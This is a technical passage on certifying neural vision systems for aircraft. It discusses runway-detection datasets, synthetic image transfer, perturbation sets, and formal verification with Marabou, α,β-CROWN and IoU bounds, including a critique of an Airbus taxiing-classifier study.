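For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues began with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough satellite imagery. Most of these have several runways, whereas the first LARD dealt with one runway at a time. For each runway, they drew ten random camera positions per distance segment and rendered them with Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. They discarded images with missing markings or with the camera inside a hillside, which left about 110,000 synthetic images.

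The generators can place the same runway a few metres apart. At 280 metres, an error of five metres moves a runway corner by about 16 pixels in the image, so each generator needed its own set of coordinates. Bougacha and colleagues placed a virtual camera directly above each threshold, trained a network on 500 hand-labelled threshold markings to find the corners, and calculated the coordinates from its output. In a certification project, someone would have to check this network too, because its mistakes would end up in the labels that developers use to judge the runway detector.

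The benchmark scores a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined area. A box counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold. Average precision combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of runways found, across all confidence thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. A detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained and tested on runways inside the ODD scored 0.967 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but 0.812 at 0.75 and 0.697 overall. It usually finds the runway but is much less reliable at drawing a tight box. IoU also scores a slightly large box much like one that cuts off a corner of the runway, although only the second omits something the next stage needs.

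Bougacha and colleagues also labelled runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the ODD, meaning that some parameter exceeded its limit but stayed within twice that limit. The first detector found 57% of these borderline runways. A second detector, trained on them as well, found 95%, but its overall score inside the ODD fell to 0.627 because the scoring counts detections of borderline runways as false alarms. To reduce this penalty, the benchmark has an extended score that counts whichever borderline runways give the detector the best result, chosen after it has run. This is useful for comparing models, but an applicant could hardly use it as a requirement, since a requirement must specify beforehand which runways the detector should report.

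### From one source of images to another

To measure transfer between generators, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors: five on images from one generator each, five on all but one generator, and one on all the generators. The detector trained on all of them had the best average, and Google Earth was the best single source. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all the others. Every test image was synthetic, so LARD 2.0 has no benchmark result for transfer to real images.

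Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, a study from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, did test on real images. They had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports for training, and generated 10,000 synthetic images of 199 airports in X-Plane, half of them at night. They tested on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight other airports. These are the average precisions, in percent:

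| Training images | Real, day | Real, night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with training that aligns the two sources | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Synthetic images clearly helped, most of all at night, but even the best detector scored about 24 points lower at night. Part of the gain may come from the additional airports rather than the night scenes. Chigot and colleagues did not report night scores for detectors trained on synthetic daytime images alone, which would help separate the two effects. The labels on the real images also contain errors. A program computed them from GPS positions, and they can be wrong if the equipment was out of calibration or a cloud hid the runway.

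X-Plane did much better in Chigot and colleagues' study than in LARD 2.0. Their detector trained only on synthetic images performed about as well on real daytime images as the one trained on real images. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different networks and test scenes, but how well a detector transfers between image generators seems to be a poor guide to how well it will work with a real camera.

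Synthetic images therefore need validation. A network may rely on something that the generator adds or leaves out, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google's undisclosed processing of satellite images may introduce biases. Cappi and colleagues accept that a developer must justify the use of synthetic images, but leave the method to future work. In LARD, five runways appear in both the synthetic training images and real footage, so a developer can test a network on synthetic and real images of the same runway. A stricter test would pair each real photograph with a rendering of the same position, light and weather, and compare the network's outputs. Such pairs are hardest to make for the conditions where developers most need synthetic images, because few real photographs of those conditions exist.

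### Judging completeness and representativeness

Cappi and colleagues take their definitions of completeness and representativeness from work on the SAE and EUROCAE standard. A dataset is complete to the extent that it covers the ODD according to specified criteria. It is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and the distribution of each parameter matches the one specified. Methods for checking either property are still immature, and EASA made them one task of MLEAP, a research project on machine learning approval. MLEAP delivered its final report in May 2024.

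Cappi and colleagues plotted LARD's camera positions and found that the training images spanned the whole approach cone. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared each image with the cone's limits and found only 7,868 of 12,212 training images, or 64%, inside. These findings can both be right, since a set of images can reach every part of the cone and also include images outside it. Ducoffe and colleagues had drawn the parameters from bell curves centred on each range, which have no hard limits and may explain some of the images outside the cone. A developer needs to check both for gaps in coverage and for images outside the operating domain.

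To check representativeness, Cappi and colleagues compared the training and test sets on the runway's position in the image and on the shape and size of the box around it. The sets looked alike, but both had few large boxes, which means few views from close to the runway. The comparison assumed that the test set represents the ODD faithfully, so it can't reveal anything missing from both sets. Matching each parameter separately is also not enough, because a dataset could have the right shares of wet runways and dusk images but no wet runways at dusk.

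Good coverage can also make a dataset less representative. LARD 2.0 draws its angles uniformly within their ranges, so a steeply banked aircraft is as common as a level one. This helps find weaknesses, but real approaches cluster near the centreline, so the average error rate over these images is not the error rate in service. Pai's failure probability weights each error by how often its input occurs. Developers could estimate those weights from recorded flight paths, which the LARD 2.0 generator accepts as input.

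The number of images is a poor measure of how much independent evidence they provide. The first LARD has about 450 training images per runway, and these are so similar that Dario and colleagues put all images of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set. LARD 2.0 splits the data by airport instead. Any confidence bound that treats near-identical images as independent will be too optimistic.

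### Which perturbation stands for which physical cause

A dataset covers the ODD only at separate points. To prove anything about the images around those points, a developer needs a perturbation set, and someone has to decide which physical cause it stands for. Elboher and colleagues used three for the taxiing classifier. One was noise, with each pixel free to change by up to $\varepsilon$. The others were uniform changes in brightness and contrast:

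$$\text{brightness: } x_i = x'_i + b \qquad \text{contrast: } x_i = \mu + c\,(x'_i - \mu)$$

Here $x'$ is the original image, $b$ and $c$ vary within chosen limits, and $\mu$ is a fixed grey level. Each of these two changes depends on a single number, which a verification tool can treat as an extra input.

Suppose camera measurements show that the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, so that $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is five standard deviations. At 32 by 32 pixels, about one image in 1,700 has at least one pixel whose noise exceeds $\varepsilon$. At 1,024 by 1,024, almost half do, and the developer would have to raise $\varepsilon$ to 0.06 to reduce the share to about 0.2%. The brightness formula fits less well, because stronger light multiplies grey levels instead of adding to them, and pixels that reach white cannot get any brighter.

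Fog looks at first like a loss of contrast. A standard approximation for even fog in daylight is

$$x_i = t_i\,x'_i + (1 - t_i)\,A, \qquad t_i = e^{-k d_i},$$

where $A$ is the grey level of the fog, $k$ its density, and $d_i$ the distance to whatever pixel $i$ shows. If everything were equally far away, this would be exactly the contrast formula with $\mu = A$. But take fog that leaves 5% of the contrast at three kilometres. The near end of a runway one kilometre away keeps 37% of its contrast, and the far end, three kilometres further on, keeps about 2%. No single value of $c$ describes both. A developer who knew the distance for every pixel could build a perturbation set from $k$ and $A$, though it would still exclude patchy fog.

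Dario and colleagues applied ready-made filters to 2,212 test images. The filters imitate fog, two kinds of blur, noise and changes in brightness, each at three strengths, which makes 33,180 altered images. This is a good way to look for weaknesses, but it tests only a sample of the possible changes and proves nothing about the rest. A "medium" fog filter also doesn't correspond to a visibility in metres, so the result is difficult to trace to an ODD that specifies one.

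A raindrop on the lens acts as a small lens and fills a patch of the image with a distorted view of another part of the scene. Requiring the network to tolerate any values in a patch of five by five pixels, at any of its 784 positions in a 32-by-32 image, would cover raindrops, dirt and dead pixels, but it would be too strict. If a distant person is only a few pixels tall, the patch can hide them completely, and no network could meet the requirement. Glare raises a similar problem because white pixels no longer show the scene. Where glare covers the object, the network should report that its view is blocked, so proving that the label never changes would prove the wrong property.

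Proofs over noise, brightness and contrast don't cover any of this, or small movements of the aircraft. A 1° roll shifts the edge of a 1,024-pixel image by about nine pixels. Where a white marking moves onto dark asphalt, a pixel might change by 0.6, twelve times an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. A developer could therefore prove robustness around every image in LARD 2.0 without covering the views between those images.

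An unfamiliar airport differs even more from the known images, since no adjustment of them produces it. Cappi and colleagues partly make up for this by sorting the contents of an image by how much they should matter. The runway's outline and main markings are essential, a control tower or tyre marks may help, and the colour of the surrounding land should make no difference. A developer can test the last of these by rendering the same approach over grass, sand and snow and requiring the same bounding box each time. But the test can't cover an airport that differs in a way nobody thought of.

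## Proving an image classifier robust: the Airbus taxiing study

Once a developer has decided how much noise, brightness and contrast may change an image, a verification tool can try to prove that no such change alters the classifier's output. At an avionics conference in San Diego in autumn 2024, Elboher and colleagues from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus presented an attempt to do this for the taxiing prototype. Airbus was already developing more robust models for real use, partly with the help of analyses like this one. The study's percentages are therefore mostly of historical interest, but its method and the difficulties it ran into are still relevant to later classifiers.

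The prototype's 32-by-32-pixel images were originally 224 by 224. Elboher and colleagues tried to prove local robustness only for the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that the network labelled correctly, since there is little point in proving that a wrong label is stable.

### The verification query

A verification query is the question of whether any image in the perturbation set $P$ makes the network $N$ give an answer in the forbidden set $Q$.

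If such an image exists, the query is "satisfiable" (SAT) and the tool returns the image as a counterexample. If none exists, the query is "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) and the network is robust at the original image. The names are easy to misread because SAT is the bad result. In practice, the tool may also run out of time or stop without an answer.

For a picture of a vehicle, the tool searches for an altered image that scores at least as high for Aircraft, Person or Negative as it does for Vehicle.

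Elboher and colleagues used five noise limits from 0 to 0.2, six brightness limits from 0 to 0.5, and nine contrast limits from 0.1 to 0.9. Noise and brightness can occur together, which gives 30 combinations, or 29 without the one that leaves the image unaltered. Adding the nine contrast limits makes 38 queries per image and 43,510 for all 1,145 images.

### How a complete verifier works

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, an open-source tool developed mainly at Stanford and the Hebrew University. It is a complete verifier for ReLU networks, so given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

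The difficulty comes from the ReLU rule, under which a unit outputs its sum when on and zero when off. Both cases are simple linear arithmetic, but the tool can't determine in advance which applies.

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two units, which compute ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$). The output is their sum, and the claim is that it never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which doesn't prove the claim. Splitting the problem by the sign of $x$ does prove it. If $x$ is 0 or positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is $x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is $-x$, which is also at most 1.

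With the prototype's roughly 8,000 units there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Marabou needs to examine only a tiny part of them. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. From the allowed range of each pixel, the tool works out a range for the input of every unit (bound propagation). A unit whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative is settled and needs no split.
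2. For each remaining unit, the tool replaces the ReLU with looser linear conditions, which allow every value the ReLU could produce and some that it couldn't. If even these conditions leave no room for a forbidden answer, this part of the problem is finished.
3. Otherwise the tool looks for values that satisfy the linear conditions and violate the true ReLU rules as little as possible. If it gets the violation down to zero, it has found a genuine counterexample and the query is SAT.
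4. If it can't, it picks the unsettled unit that seems to affect the violation most and splits the problem in two, with that unit on in one half and off in the other. Each half goes back to step 1 with the extra information.

The query is UNSAT when every part is finished without a counterexample.

Each split can double the number of subproblems, so splitting thirty unsettled units could produce about a billion. Levy and Perl note that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. One reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, with each input standing for a statement that is true or false. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

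The number of units that remain unsettled depends heavily on the perturbation. If the earlier unit that reads all 1,024 pixels has weights of 0.1 for half of them and −0.1 for the other half, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel can move its sum by up to 5.12 in either direction. The unit is then unsettled whenever its sum on the original image is less than 5.12 from zero. A uniform brightness shift of 0.05 doesn't change the sum, because the positive and negative weights cancel.

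Brightness and contrast queries also have only one free number. As the brightness shift increases across its range, units switch on or off at certain points, and the whole network is linear between those points. A tool can check these intervals one at a time. This shortcut isn't available for noise queries, which have 1,024 free numbers.

An UNSAT answer is only as reliable as the program that gives it. Wu and colleagues therefore added an option that makes Marabou record its proof. The proof is a tree with one branch for each case. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers. A checker multiplies the linear conditions by them and adds up the results to get a contradiction, such as a number that would have to be both below 3 and above 4. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search for anything. The option worked with only some of Marabou's features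 and not, for instance, when Marabou ran on several processors in parallel. Elboher and colleagues left using the proof-producing version to future work, so their UNSAT results depend on Marabou itself being correct.

### Encoding brightness and contrast

Marabou and similar tools accept queries in which each input varies within its own limits. This works for noise, which can change each pixel independently by up to $\varepsilon$, but not for brightness, which changes all the pixels together. Elboher and colleagues solved this problem by adding a layer in front of the network.

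For brightness, the new layer has the 1,024 original pixels and one extra input, $b$. It passes both on with a weight of 1:

$$x_i = 1\cdot x'_i + 1\cdot b, \qquad -\beta \le b \le \beta.$$

If the engineers fix every $x'_i$ at its original value, only $b$ can vary, and the query covers brightness alone. If they also let each $x'_i$ vary by up to $\varepsilon$, the query covers noise and brightness together. They need to build the extended network only once, because they specify each image through the limits on the inputs.

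For contrast, the new layer has a single input, $c$:

$$x_i = (x'_i - \mu)\cdot c + \mu, \qquad 1-\gamma \le c \le 1+\gamma.$$

Here $\mu$ is 0.2585, or about 66 on a scale from 0 to 255. The weight on $c$ is $x'_i - \mu$ and the bias is $\mu$. The image is therefore part of the network's weights, so the engineers had to build a new network for every image.

It also explains why Elboher and colleagues didn't combine contrast with noise. If each pixel first receives noise $n_i$ and the contrast then changes, the result is

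$$x_i = \mu + c\,(x'_i + n_i - \mu) = \mu + c\,(x'_i - \mu) + c\,n_i.$$

The last term multiplies two unknowns. A layer with fixed weights can't do this, and most verification tools handle only the linear operations that such a layer performs. Elboher and colleagues saw no immediate way around this limitation.

There does seem to be one, though, if the noise comes after the change in contrast:

$$x_i = \mu + c\,(x'_i - \mu) + m_i.$$

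This is linear in $c$ and $m_i$, so an added layer with 1,025 inputs can represent it. This order is arguably also more realistic when haze reduces the scene's contrast and the camera's sensor then adds noise. It can also cover the other order, because $c$ is at most $1+\gamma$ and so $c\,n_i$ is at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. For example, a proof that allows $m_i$ to reach 0.055 covers noise of 0.05 followed by a contrast change of up to 10%. The same method can combine brightness and contrast, with only two free numbers. Combining contrast and noise would probably take at least as long to verify as noise alone.

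None of these formulas limits pixel values to the range between black and white. A typical pixel in these images is fairly dark, and lowering a value of 0.26 by 0.5 gives −0.24, which no camera can record. Some counterexamples at the larger brightness limits may therefore be impossible images. The more serious problem for certification is that a proof for uniform shifts doesn't cover real underexposed photographs, in which the dark pixels all stop at zero while the bright ones keep falling.

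### Saving calls to the verifier

Some queries took hours, so Elboher and colleagues reduced the number they had to run by using the fact that the perturbation sets are nested. Every image allowed under a noise limit of 0.05 is also allowed under a limit of 0.1. A counterexample at 0.05 is therefore a counterexample at 0.1, and a proof at 0.1 also holds at 0.05. The same is true of brightness and contrast.

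For noise and brightness together, the results for one image form a grid. Here is a made-up image with four limits for each. The numbers show the order of the calls, and the algorithm deduces all the other entries:

| Noise limit | Brightness 0 | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.2 | Brightness 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1: SAT | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| 0.10 | 2: SAT | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| 0.05 | 3: UNSAT | 4: UNSAT | 5: SAT | SAT |
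| 0 | UNSAT | UNSAT | 6: UNSAT | 7: SAT |

The algorithm starts in the top left corner, with the most noise and no change in brightness. The first call returns SAT, so everything to the right in that row is also SAT, and the algorithm moves down. The second call also returns SAT, so the algorithm moves down again. The third returns UNSAT, so everything below it in that column is also UNSAT, and the algorithm moves right. It continues this way along the boundary between SAT and UNSAT, which is always shaped like a staircase.

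Every call finishes either a row or a column, so an $m \times m$ grid needs at most $2m - 1$ calls instead of $m^2$. The example needs seven calls for 16 entries, and a 100 by 100 grid would need at most 199 instead of 10,000.

In the study, the algorithm made 13,231 calls to Marabou and deduced 59% of the answers. That is about 11.6 calls per image, although a five-by-six grid should need no more than ten. The extra calls come from timeouts. A call that times out settles neither a row nor a column, so the algorithm runs a binary search over the remaining noise limits in that column before moving on. The appendix lists roughly 8,000 answers that came directly from the verifier. Most of the other 5,000 or so calls presumably reached the time limit of 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours). If so, they used on the order of 30,000 hours of computing without producing an answer.

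Contrast has only one limit to vary, so a binary search is enough. According to the counts in the appendix, Marabou first checked all 1,145 images at a limit of 0.5. It then tried a limit of 0.7 on the 839 images that passed and 0.2 on the 306 that failed. For nearly every image, three or four calls to Marabou determined the result at all nine limits. The algorithm made 3,915 calls in total and deduced the other 62% of the results.

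### What the verifier proved

Elboher and colleagues limited the noise and brightness analysis to 80 hours per image. The analysis reached that limit for 48 of the 1,145 images, and they reported results for the other 1,097. The table below counts the 48 as undecided. The last column divides the number of proofs by all 1,342 test images, including the 197 that the network labelled wrongly to begin with.

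| Perturbation | Largest change to a pixel, in grey levels out of 255 | Proven robust | Counterexample found | Undecided | Proven, as a share of all 1,342 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 0.1 | 19 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 82.2% |
| Contrast 0.5 | 95 | 839 | 306 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Contrast 0.9 | 170 | 241 | 901 | 3 | 18.0% |
| Brightness 0.1 | 26 | 1,073 | 24 | 48 | 80.0% |
| Brightness 0.5 | 128 | 958 | 139 | 48 | 71.4% |
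| Noise 0.05 | 13 | 235 | 325 | 585 | 17.5% |
| Noise 0.1 | 26 | 14 | 829 | 302 | 1.0% |
| Noise 0.2 | 51 | 2 | 1,087 | 56 | 0.1% |

The contrast figures in the second column are for a white pixel, which changes the most. At a contrast limit of 0.1, a black pixel changes by only about seven grey levels.

The undecided images matter most at a noise limit of 0.05. Elboher and colleagues chart the share of proofs at this limit as 22.2%, but the network does not necessarily fail on the other 78%. Marabou found counterexamples for only 325 images and reached no answer for 585. The number of robust images is therefore between 235 and 820, or 17.5% to 61.1% of the whole test set. At a noise limit of 0.1, the range is narrower, from 1.0% to 23.5%, and the network is clearly fragile.

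Counterexamples were generally quicker to find than proofs. At a noise limit of 0.05, counterexamples took an average of 51 seconds and proofs 315 seconds. At 0.1, counterexamples still averaged 51 seconds, but proofs averaged 1,887. An image that stayed undecided after six hours may therefore be more likely to be robust than one picked at random. But it may instead have a counterexample that is unusually hard to find, so an applicant couldn't count it as proven robust.

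Combining perturbations reduces the number of proofs further. There are 235 proofs with noise of 0.05 alone, 194 with an added brightness shift of up to 0.1, and 52 with an added shift of up to 0.5. Real images usually vary in several ways at once, so the combined figures are closer to what a certification case would need than the separate ones.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. For noise of 0.05 and brightness of 0.5, the appendix lists 1,093 images with counterexamples and 52 with proofs, a total of 1,145, but the analysis used only 1,097 images. Raising the noise or brightness limit enlarges the set of allowed changes to an image, so the number of images with counterexamples can't fall and the number with proofs can't rise. Yet the appendix lists only 936 images with counterexamples when the noise limit rises to 0.1, and at noise of 0.2 it lists one proof for brightness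 of 0.1 and two for brightness of 0.2. The chart also shows 22.2% where the appendix lists 235 of 1,097 images, which is 21.4%. These inconsistencies don't change the broad result, but a certification authority would expect the figures to agree, and it is easy to check that the counts rise and fall as they should.

At a contrast limit of 0.9, $c$ can fall to 0.1, which leaves an almost uniform grey square. If $c$ fell to zero, every image would be the same square and get the same label. The 241 images that passed at 0.9 may therefore belong mostly to whichever class the network assigns to a nearly blank picture. If that class is Negative, these proofs are easy to obtain and not worth much. If it is Vehicle, they mean that the network still reports a vehicle when hardly anything is left to see.

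### Is the network really more sensitive to noise?

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. This follows partly from how the perturbations are defined. A noise limit of 0.1 lets each pixel change independently by up to 0.1, so the noise set contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1. It also contains every contrast change of up to 0.1, because such a change moves even a white pixel by at most 0.074. Any network will therefore have at least as many counterexamples for noise of 0.1 as for brightness of 0.1.

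The network is vulnerable to small changes that differ from pixel to pixel. Of the 1,097 images, 24 have a counterexample for brightness of 0.1, and at least 829 have one for noise of 0.1. The definitions alone don't imply a gap this large. A fairer comparison uses sets of changes where neither contains the other. Noise of up to 13 grey levels changed the label of at least 325 images, whereas brightness shifts of up to 128 levels changed only 139.

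Elboher and colleagues discuss sensor noise and poor light as sources of noise, but they measured the worst case. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the results don't show that the network is sensitive to the noise of an actual camera. To find out how often ordinary noise changes a label, a developer could use the random sampling that Levy and Perl prefer.

Resampling makes the difference larger still. The camera's noise enters the 224-by-224 image, and each pixel of the small image replaces a seven-by-seven block of pixels. If resampling averages the 49 pixels and their noise is independent, it reduces the noise by a factor of seven. A standard deviation of 0.01 in the camera image then becomes about 0.0014, and five standard deviations become 0.007, or roughly two grey levels. The smallest noise limit in the study was 0.05, about seven times as large as those five standard deviations.

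The study may therefore have skipped the range that matters most for sensor noise. Every perturbation allowed at 0.007 is also allowed at 0.05, so the network is robust on at least as many images at the smaller limit. The proofs should also be easier there, because fewer units would be unsettled. EASA's request for a perturbation size that represents the operating domain would have supported using limits like these. The calculation doesn't apply to every kind of noise, because compression can disturb neighbouring pixels together and a faulty pixel can change by far more than any of the limits.

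Elboher and colleagues find the results for brightness and contrast "somehow reassuring", because weather and light are hard to predict, whereas engineers can measure and reduce some of a camera's noise. That is reasonable for uniform changes, but the proofs do not cover real fog or shadows that move with the daylight.

The study also describes the network's robustness to brightness and contrast as similar. This is true at the lower limits. At 0.1, Marabou proved 97.8% of the images robust to brightness changes and 96.3% to contrast changes, but at 0.5 the figures are 87.3% and 73.3%. However, the same limit isn't equivalent for the two changes, because a brightness shift moves every pixel equally, while a contrast change leaves pixels near $\mu$ almost untouched. Determining which weakness is worse would require giving both scales a common physical meaning, such as a measured range of exposure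 or visibility.

### How far verifiers have come since

Elboher and colleagues planned to continue with larger Airbus networks and higher-resolution images. To make this feasible, they wanted to try abstraction, which replaces a network with a smaller one built so that any proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

Levy and Perl argue that exact proofs are infeasible beyond a few thousand neurons. The Airbus study partly supports this, since half of the correctly labelled images were undecided at the smallest noise limit. But with the same 8,000 units, Marabou answered every contrast query at limits up to 0.6 and, for the 1,097 reported images, every brightness query. The difficulty evidently depends not only on the size of the network but also on how much of the input can vary, by how much, and how the developer trained the network.

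The best evidence on current tools comes from an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of problems. Marabou, which came second overall in 2023, isn't among the seven. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 problems in the main track, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437. Like Marabou, α,β-CROWN splits ReLU cases and computes bounds, but it runs many of these calculations at once on a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination.

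These are some of the image problems:

| Problem set | Parameters | Input values | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small colour photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Each pixel, slightly |
| Vision transformer, a different type of network | About 70,000 | 3,072 | Each pixel, by 1 level out of 255 |
| MetaRoom, indoor scenes from a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera position or angle |
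| YOLO, a simplified object detector | Up to 37 million | 8,112 | The image, within set limits |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | From one pixel to all of them |

A parameter is a single weight or bias, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with 8,000 ReLU units. But researchers are clearly trying to verify much larger networks than the Airbus prototype, and in much less time. Each CIFAR-100 problem has a limit of 100 seconds, compared with over six hours in the Airbus study.

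The perturbations, however, are often tiny. The noise in the transformer problems is one grey level, whereas the smallest limit in the Airbus study was about thirteen. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. A one-degree turn by an aircraft is about 4,000 times larger, so a developer would need thousands of proofs per scene to cover it in such steps, for one direction of movement alone.

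For several sets, the organisers or contributors kept the problems hard by removing images that a simple method could already verify, and most of those for which an attack quickly found a counterexample. The share of problems solved is therefore not the share of ordinary images for which a proof is possible. A set can also be in the competition even if no tool has solved much of it, so including VGG-16 doesn't mean that anyone can verify a network of that size against noise in every pixel of an image.

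Some of the progress comes from the networks instead of the tools. The competition includes networks trained to make proofs easier, for example by penalising computed bounds that are too wide. This can lower accuracy, so a developer has to check that the network still recognises enough vehicles. But the approach is useful to manufacturers, because they control the training and can design a classifier that is easier to verify.

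The tools are still improving. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a part of α,β-CROWN that uses the linear conditions found so far to cut away regions that need no further search. The α,β-CROWN team reports that this more than halved both the problem size and the running time on one set of control problems. MATLAB, a widely used engineering program, has had an interface to α,β-CROWN since its 2026a release. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates the interface on networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Those networks have 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so they are far easier to verify than networks that process camera images. The organisers of VNN-COMP scheduled the next round of the competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

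Wrong answers are rarer than timeouts but worse for certification. Kaulen and colleagues deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and give ten for a correct one. They also include problems where every network has a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof there points to a bug. By their strictest count, three tools gave 62 incorrect or unsupported answers in the main track, and the winner gave none. Most of the 62 came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't claim to give proofs.

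The count of wrong answers depends on how computers round. Some counterexamples broke the property on one computer and not on another, because the two rounded their sums differently. When Kaulen and colleagues accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number of wrong answers from tools other than SobolBox rose from 7 to 58. The same disagreement could arise between a manufacturer's workstation and the aircraft's computer. One remedy is to have the verifier prove that the correct label's score always exceeds the others by more than the largest possible rounding error, so that both machines give the same label. The manufacturer then has to calculate that error for the flight computer, and the stricter query will leave a few more images without a proof.

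## Proofs for runway detectors and position estimators

A landing system has to estimate the aircraft's position numerically, because correctly classifying every image as "runway" does not show whether the aircraft is on the centreline or thirty metres to the left of it.

The usual system works like the landing aid described earlier. One network draws a box around the runway, a second finds the runway's corners or other key points inside the box, and a geometric calculation uses these points to estimate the aircraft's pose (its position and attitude). Airbus, Boeing and Daedalean have all studied such systems, according to slides by Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025).

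The geometry step usually relies on a method called Perspective-n-Point (PnP). The key points' coordinates on the ground are known, so a program can search for the camera pose from which they would appear closest to where the network found them. A pixel error matters much more at long distances. If a program used the 1,024-pixel camera from the earlier LARD 2.0 example and estimated distance only from the apparent width of a 45-metre-wide runway, making the runway one pixel too wide at 6,000 metres would give an estimate of about 5,200 metres. The same error at 280 metres would give 278 metres. PnP uses more points, which helps, but the network must still locate key points more accurately when the runway is far away.

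A proof for a system that detects runways and estimates position needs definitions of an acceptable box and acceptable key points, and a link from both to the pose.

### Interval bounds and CROWN

Most work on landing systems uses methods that calculate bounds on a network's output without trying every case. The simplest, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries the pixels' ranges forward layer by layer, much as Marabou does in its first step, until it reaches the output. This takes little more computing than running the network twice.

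The small network from the section on the taxiing classifier shows how IBP can overestimate a network's output. The network computes ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$) for $x$ between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 1, but IBP gives an upper limit of 2 because it replaces each unit with a separate range, which leaves out the fact that the two units are never on together.

CROWN keeps track of how the units depend on the input. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, describe the general procedure. Suppose the sum $z$ that enters a ReLU can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. The ReLU then lies below the straight line

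$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

and above either the line 0 or the line $z$, whichever leaves the smaller gap. The tool replaces every unsettled unit with such lines, and then substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until the output's limits depend only on the pixels.

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both units, so the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to 1 for every $x$, so CROWN proves the claim in one pass, whereas Marabou would split the problem by the sign of $x$.

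The lines still leave gaps. At $x = 0$ the true output is 0, but the lines allow anything up to 1. These gaps accumulate in a deep network, so CROWN may fail to prove a property that holds. Both methods are incomplete verifiers on their own, but become complete when combined with splitting, as in α,β-CROWN.

### Proving that the box stays close enough

A team from Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, applied these methods to a runway detector. The label no longer matters because there is only one type of object, so the team judged each predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. If $g$ is the true box and $N(x)$ the box that the network predicts for image $x$, the detector is stable over the perturbation set $P$ when

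$$\min_{x \in P}\ \text{IoU}\big(N(x),\, g\big) \ge t.$$

The usual threshold $t$ is 0.5. Because the requirement refers to the true box, a prediction that is stable but wrong fails it.

The verification first uses IBP or CROWN to compute a range for each of the four edges of the predicted box, then calculates the lowest IoU that those ranges allow.

Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 and each predicted edge can lie up to 1 unit inside the corresponding true edge. The smallest possible prediction is 8 by 8 and lies entirely within the true box, so the lowest IoU is 64/100 = 0.64, and the detector passes.

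Naive interval arithmetic gives a different answer because it treats each part of the formula separately. The overlap and the area of the predicted box both lie between 64 and 100. The combined area is the predicted area plus the true area minus the overlap, so it ranges from 64 + 100 − 100 = 64 to 100 + 100 − 64 = 136. Dividing the smallest overlap by the largest combined area gives 64/136 = 0.47, and the proof fails. No box in the example has this IoU. It would need an overlap of 64 and a predicted area of 100, but every box lies inside the true one, so its overlap equals its area. The naive upper limit is 100/64 = 1.56, which is impossible for an IoU.

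The team avoided this by calculating the minimum of the whole formula. The IoU rises as an edge moves towards its true position and falls once it moves past, so the minimum occurs with every edge at one end of its range. Four edges give only 16 combinations to check, and the result is exact for the given ranges. It may still be lower than the lowest IoU the network can produce, because the ranges from CROWN may be too wide.

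The team tested the method on 40 images from LARD, using a small network that outputs the four edges of a single box. With CROWN providing the ranges, the results were these:

| Change to the image | Limit | Limit in grey levels out of 255 | Proven with the naive bound | Proven with the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
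| Noise | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
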